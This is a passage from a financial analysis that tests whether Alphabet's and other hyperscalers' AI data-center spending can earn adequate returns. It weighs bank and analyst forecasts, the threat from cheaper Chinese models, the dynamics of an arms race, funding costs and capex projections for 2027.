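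Goldman leaves out leases and computing rented from other companies, both of which Alphabet uses heavily. It also puts off estimating the return on spending after 2027, even though it expects the six companies to spend a further $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030. At the same ratio of revenue to capex, they would need about $3.4 trillion more revenue. Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research has suggested that the industry might need as much as $10 trillion of AI revenue a year if data center spending continues at its current level. That is about nine times the annual average of the $3.4 trillion, so Berezin is probably counting more than payments for computing.

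A second Goldman team, led by Ryan Hammond, estimated that five hyperscalers would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). That matches the low end of the first team's range, which is about $0.9 trillion over three years for a zero return.

Goldman recommends buying the shares of all six companies in its main calculation. Like other investment banks, it can also earn fees when such companies sell bonds and shares. However, its assumptions are public enough for readers to check, and the numbers show problems with them.

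### Evidence that the spending is paying off

Goldman's analysts think hyperscalers almost certainly earn more than 15% on the equipment they already have. 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) reports that investors now also accept that spending from 2023 to 2025 is earning good returns, in some cases better than expected. This fits the growth in Cloud's profit. But the six companies spent $633 billion in those three years, little more than a third of what Goldman expects them to spend in 2026 and 2027. The earlier equipment also came into use when computing was scarce, and it may no longer be scarce when the new equipment is a few years old.

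Morgan Stanley estimates that renting out AI chips currently brings in $22.9 billion per gigawatt a year, a return of about 31%. A company that sells access to AI models on its own infrastructure brings in $30.4 billion per gigawatt a year, a return of about 46%. If it has to rent the infrastructure, the return falls to 25%. Google does all three, though it describes renting infrastructure from others as temporary.

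Goldman's 15% target requires chip rents of $11.6 billion per gigawatt, so rents could fall by almost half from Morgan Stanley's figure and still meet the target. But rents may come under pressure as supply grows. Goldman expects the industry to add 20 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028, which is more than in the two previous years combined. Alphabet's 2026 servers would still have most of their assumed life left in 2028.

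The cost of a gigawatt is rising too. Nvidia says it receives about $25 billion per gigawatt for its Blackwell systems and will receive about $40 billion for the next generation, Rubin. If the land and buildings cost $13 billion, as Goldman's split implies, a gigawatt of Rubin systems would cost $53 billion and need nearly $15 billion of revenue a year. Alphabet may be able to build for less because it designs its own TPUs, an advantage Ashkenazi mentioned in July but did not quantify.

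Morningstar's *Alphabet Earnings* argued after the July results that returns on the spending were already showing up in Alphabet's main businesses, citing growth of 82% in Cloud and 17% in Search. Morningstar kept its estimate of a share's fair value at $433, which was 27% above the market price before the results and 52% above the price after the October fall.

Third-quarter results strengthened only half of that argument, because Cloud's growth rose to 103% but Search's fell to 12%. Morningstar also expected growth to speed up as hardware sales increased in 2027, though the hardware it sells is separate from the data centers counted in Alphabet's capex. The analysts who wrote the note own no shares in Alphabet, but their firm has a published estimate to defend.

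Gerut calls Dan Ives, who gave more weight to Cloud's growth than to the weak Search figure in October, "characteristically bullish", so his approval is less informative than that of an analyst who often changes sides. David Wagner, who manages money at Aptus Capital Advisors, described investors' fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise", meaning that AI answers could replace the searches that earn Google its advertising revenue. His firm's clients gain or lose depending on how well he judges such risks, but that does not show whether he wants Alphabet's shares to rise or fall.

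Ives and Wagner could both be right. If Cloud earned an extra $20 billion a year from the new equipment while AI reduced Search's profit by $10 billion, the equipment would still have earned its 10%, but Alphabet's total profit would have risen by only $10 billion. Whether to subtract Search's loss from the return depends on whether it would have happened without the spending, as it would if people had left Google for a rival's chatbot anyway.

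### Cheaper models from China

Christopher Wood of Jefferies has the bleakest forecast. His base case, quoted by Open Magazine, is "massive capital destruction in the US", and he expects cheaper Chinese open-source models to take market share. Anyone can download such a model and run it without paying its developer. Wood cites Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that he says achieves an estimated 95% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

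His main evidence on market share comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection.

| Tokens processed through OpenRouter, in trillions | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Chinese share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 19 July 2026 | 36.4 | 7.4 | 83% |
| Week to 27 September 2026 | 76.1 | 14.2 | 84% |

Chinese models had processed only 4.4 trillion tokens a week in late April, so their rise was extremely fast, but their share hardly changed after July. Use of the US models on OpenRouter almost doubled in ten weeks, so the market did not appear to be abandoning them.

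OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers can switch models easily, so they are more likely than most to choose a cheap one. Large companies often buy directly from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Pichai said in July that customers' direct use of Google's models had reached 22 billion tokens a minute, according to AllMind's transcript. That is 222 trillion a week, six times as many as the leading Chinese models processed through OpenRouter. By October, Google's figure was about 320 trillion a week, a little over four times the Chinese total for late September. Use of the Chinese models grew faster in percentage terms, but Google added more tokens.

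Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. At the average market price of $0.98 per million tokens that Wood cites, all the Chinese traffic on OpenRouter in the September week would have cost about $75 million. At that rate, the annual total would be $3.9 billion, or 3% of Cloud's annual revenue, and the true figure is probably lower because Chinese models are cheap.

The fall in token prices is a more serious threat than the loss of OpenRouter users. A data center's revenue is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens it can produce and sell. With the average price down 52% from its May peak, it has to sell 2.1 times as many to earn the same revenue. Better chips and software can make this possible. Pichai said in July that engineering improvements had cut the cost of an answer in AI Mode to its lowest level since the product's launch. But the owner of older chips has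 to compete at the new price with equipment that produces fewer tokens.

Google's direct exposure to these prices looks limited. At the average price of $0.98 per million tokens, the 320 trillion tokens its customers use each week would bring in about $16 billion a year, or 13% of Cloud's revenue. Google may charge more or less than the average, but most of Cloud's revenue evidently comes from other sources. Google is more exposed through AI laboratories that rent its computing capacity and sell tokens themselves.

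A customer who switches to a Chinese open model still needs chips to run it. Google offers other companies' models alongside its own, so a customer could drop Gemini and still rent Google's chips. Wood's forecast is therefore more convincing for companies whose main product is a model than for the owners of data centers. It would apply to Alphabet if customers ran the models in China or on their own equipment, or if cheaper models needed so much less computing that demand for chips fell. So far, token prices have fallen but computing has remained scarce.

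Wood expects a major "reset" soon but gives no date, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. 龙 reports that since 2023 he has recommended owning the chipmakers that supply hyperscalers instead of the hyperscalers themselves. This is consistent with his argument, because a chipmaker keeps its money even if the buyer never earns a return. His recommendation also does well for as long as the spending he criticizes continues. His employer, Jefferies, is an investment bank and, like Goldman, has a general interest in selling research and arranging deals.

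### Spending to keep up with rivals

Wood's July report also called the spending an "arms race", which suggests another reason returns could disappoint. Each company may have a good reason to build even if they would all earn more if they all built less.

Suppose Millbrook and its only rival each earn $30 million a year. Either can build a large data center, and the table shows each company's yearly profit after the cost of any center it builds.

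| Profit in millions: Millbrook / rival | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Millbrook does not build | $30 / $30 | $15 / $40 |
| Millbrook builds | $40 / $15 | $20 / $20 |

Millbrook earns more by building whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival, so both build. Each then earns $20 million a year instead of $30 million. Millbrook's managers can truthfully say that the data center was worth building, since the company would have earned $15 million without it, but its shareholders are still worse off than before either company built.

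Ashkenazi has promised to invest while returns are attractive. Alphabet could keep that promise even if its total profit grew slowly or shrank, because it could judge returns against what it would lose by falling behind. The arms-race argument fits Search best, where some of the spending protects revenue that Google already has. It fits Cloud less well for now, because an arms race that had already damaged profits should have narrowed Cloud's margin, which instead rose to 36.2% in October.

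The companies would find it hard to stop together. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly called recently for slower development of the most advanced AI for safety reasons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused, and Meta's shares later rose 18%. Wood suspects that the appeal was partly an attempt to limit competition because computing had become too expensive or demand was leveling off. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, and use of Google's models rose 45% between July and October, which counts against a general leveling off of demand.

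Wood also compares the present with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. Earnings per share at S&P 500 companies have grown 18% a year for three years, while the profits of non-financial companies in the US national accounts have grown 5% a year. The gap was last this wide at the peak of that bubble. Gains on shareholdings can explain part of the gap, because they count toward reported earnings but not toward profits in the national accounts. So the comparison is better evidence that reported profits are inflated than that data centers will lose money.

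The telecommunications companies of the dot-com period are a closer parallel. They laid fiber-optic cable far ahead of demand, and several went bankrupt even though internet traffic kept growing. Many investors in nineteenth-century railways also lost money on lines that proved useful. In both cases, people judged the technology correctly but misjudged who would profit from it. Alphabet differs in that customers are using its new capacity almost immediately and its advertising business can absorb losses. But cable and track could sit unused for decades and still be useful, whereas a server loses much of its value within a few years. A glut of servers would therefore clear sooner but leave the owner with less of value.

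### The cost of money

Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com, a financial news and data site, argued in July that Alphabet's returns now have to exceed a rising cost of funding. The third-quarter accounts support his premise, because capital spending already exceeded operating cash flow and Alphabet had to fund any further increase from reserves, lenders or new shareholders.

How long servers last affects the income Alphabet needs from them far more than a one-point increase in the cost of money does. Suppose $120 billion of servers last six years and Alphabet needs a 10% yearly return on the money still invested. The servers must then bring in $27.6 billion a year after running costs. If the required return rises to 11%, that figure increases by 3%, to $28.4 billion. If the return stays at 10% but the servers last only four years, it increases by 37%, to $37.9 billion.

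The same one-point increase raises the required income more for buildings, by 8% over 25 years, because the money stays invested for longer. Monteiro's argument also becomes stronger if Alphabet's capex grows much faster than its operating cash flow, since lenders might then demand interest rates several points higher. His employer depends on investors' attention, which gives him an incentive to make striking comments, but he has no evident reason to favor lower or higher spending by Alphabet.

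### Forecasts for 2027

Alphabet has said only that capex will increase significantly in 2027, with details to follow. The figures in circulation are outsiders' forecasts.

| Forecast for Alphabet's 2027 capex | Amount | Increase over $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, earlier forecast | $250 billion | 25% |
| Goldman Sachs, September (implied) | $270 billion | 35% |
| Robert Castellano, July | Nearly $300 billion | Up to 50% |
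| Fortune, October | $300 billion | 50% |
| Deutsche Bank, July | About $325 billion | 63% |

The Goldman figure is its two-year total of $470 billion minus $200 billion for 2026. It may slightly understate total capex because Goldman was counting only AI computing. Gerut's Fortune article does not name the source of the $300 billion. The Deutsche Bank and Castellano forecasts come from 李's *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调*, published just before the July results. Castellano, who runs the research firm The Information Network, expected Alphabet to repeat that 2027 spending would be close to $300 billion, but Alphabet had given no such figure. Deutsche Bank also forecast $365–370 billion for 2028.

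Deutsche Bank, like Goldman, can earn fees from companies that raise money to build. Castellano sells research on the technology industry, and that business benefits when investment rises. These interests don't prove that the forecasts are too high, and recent forecasts have been too low. Since the start of 2026, analysts have raised their combined 2026–2027 capex forecasts for Alphabet and four other hyperscalers by 66%, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion.

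In October Wood doubted that the four largest hyperscalers would spend as much in 2027 as the average forecast of $993 billion, up from $723 billion in 2026. Their combined free cash flow had fallen from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts expected it to turn negative in the third.

Alphabet would find it hard to cover capex of $300 billion from current income. Its operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, and would have to grow by 67% for free cash flow to break even in 2027. If operating cash flow grew by 25%, as revenue did in the third quarter, the company would be $75 billion short. Alphabet could cover that for a year from its reserves and credit, but investors would want to see much more profit from the 2026 equipment before they paid for another increase in 2028.
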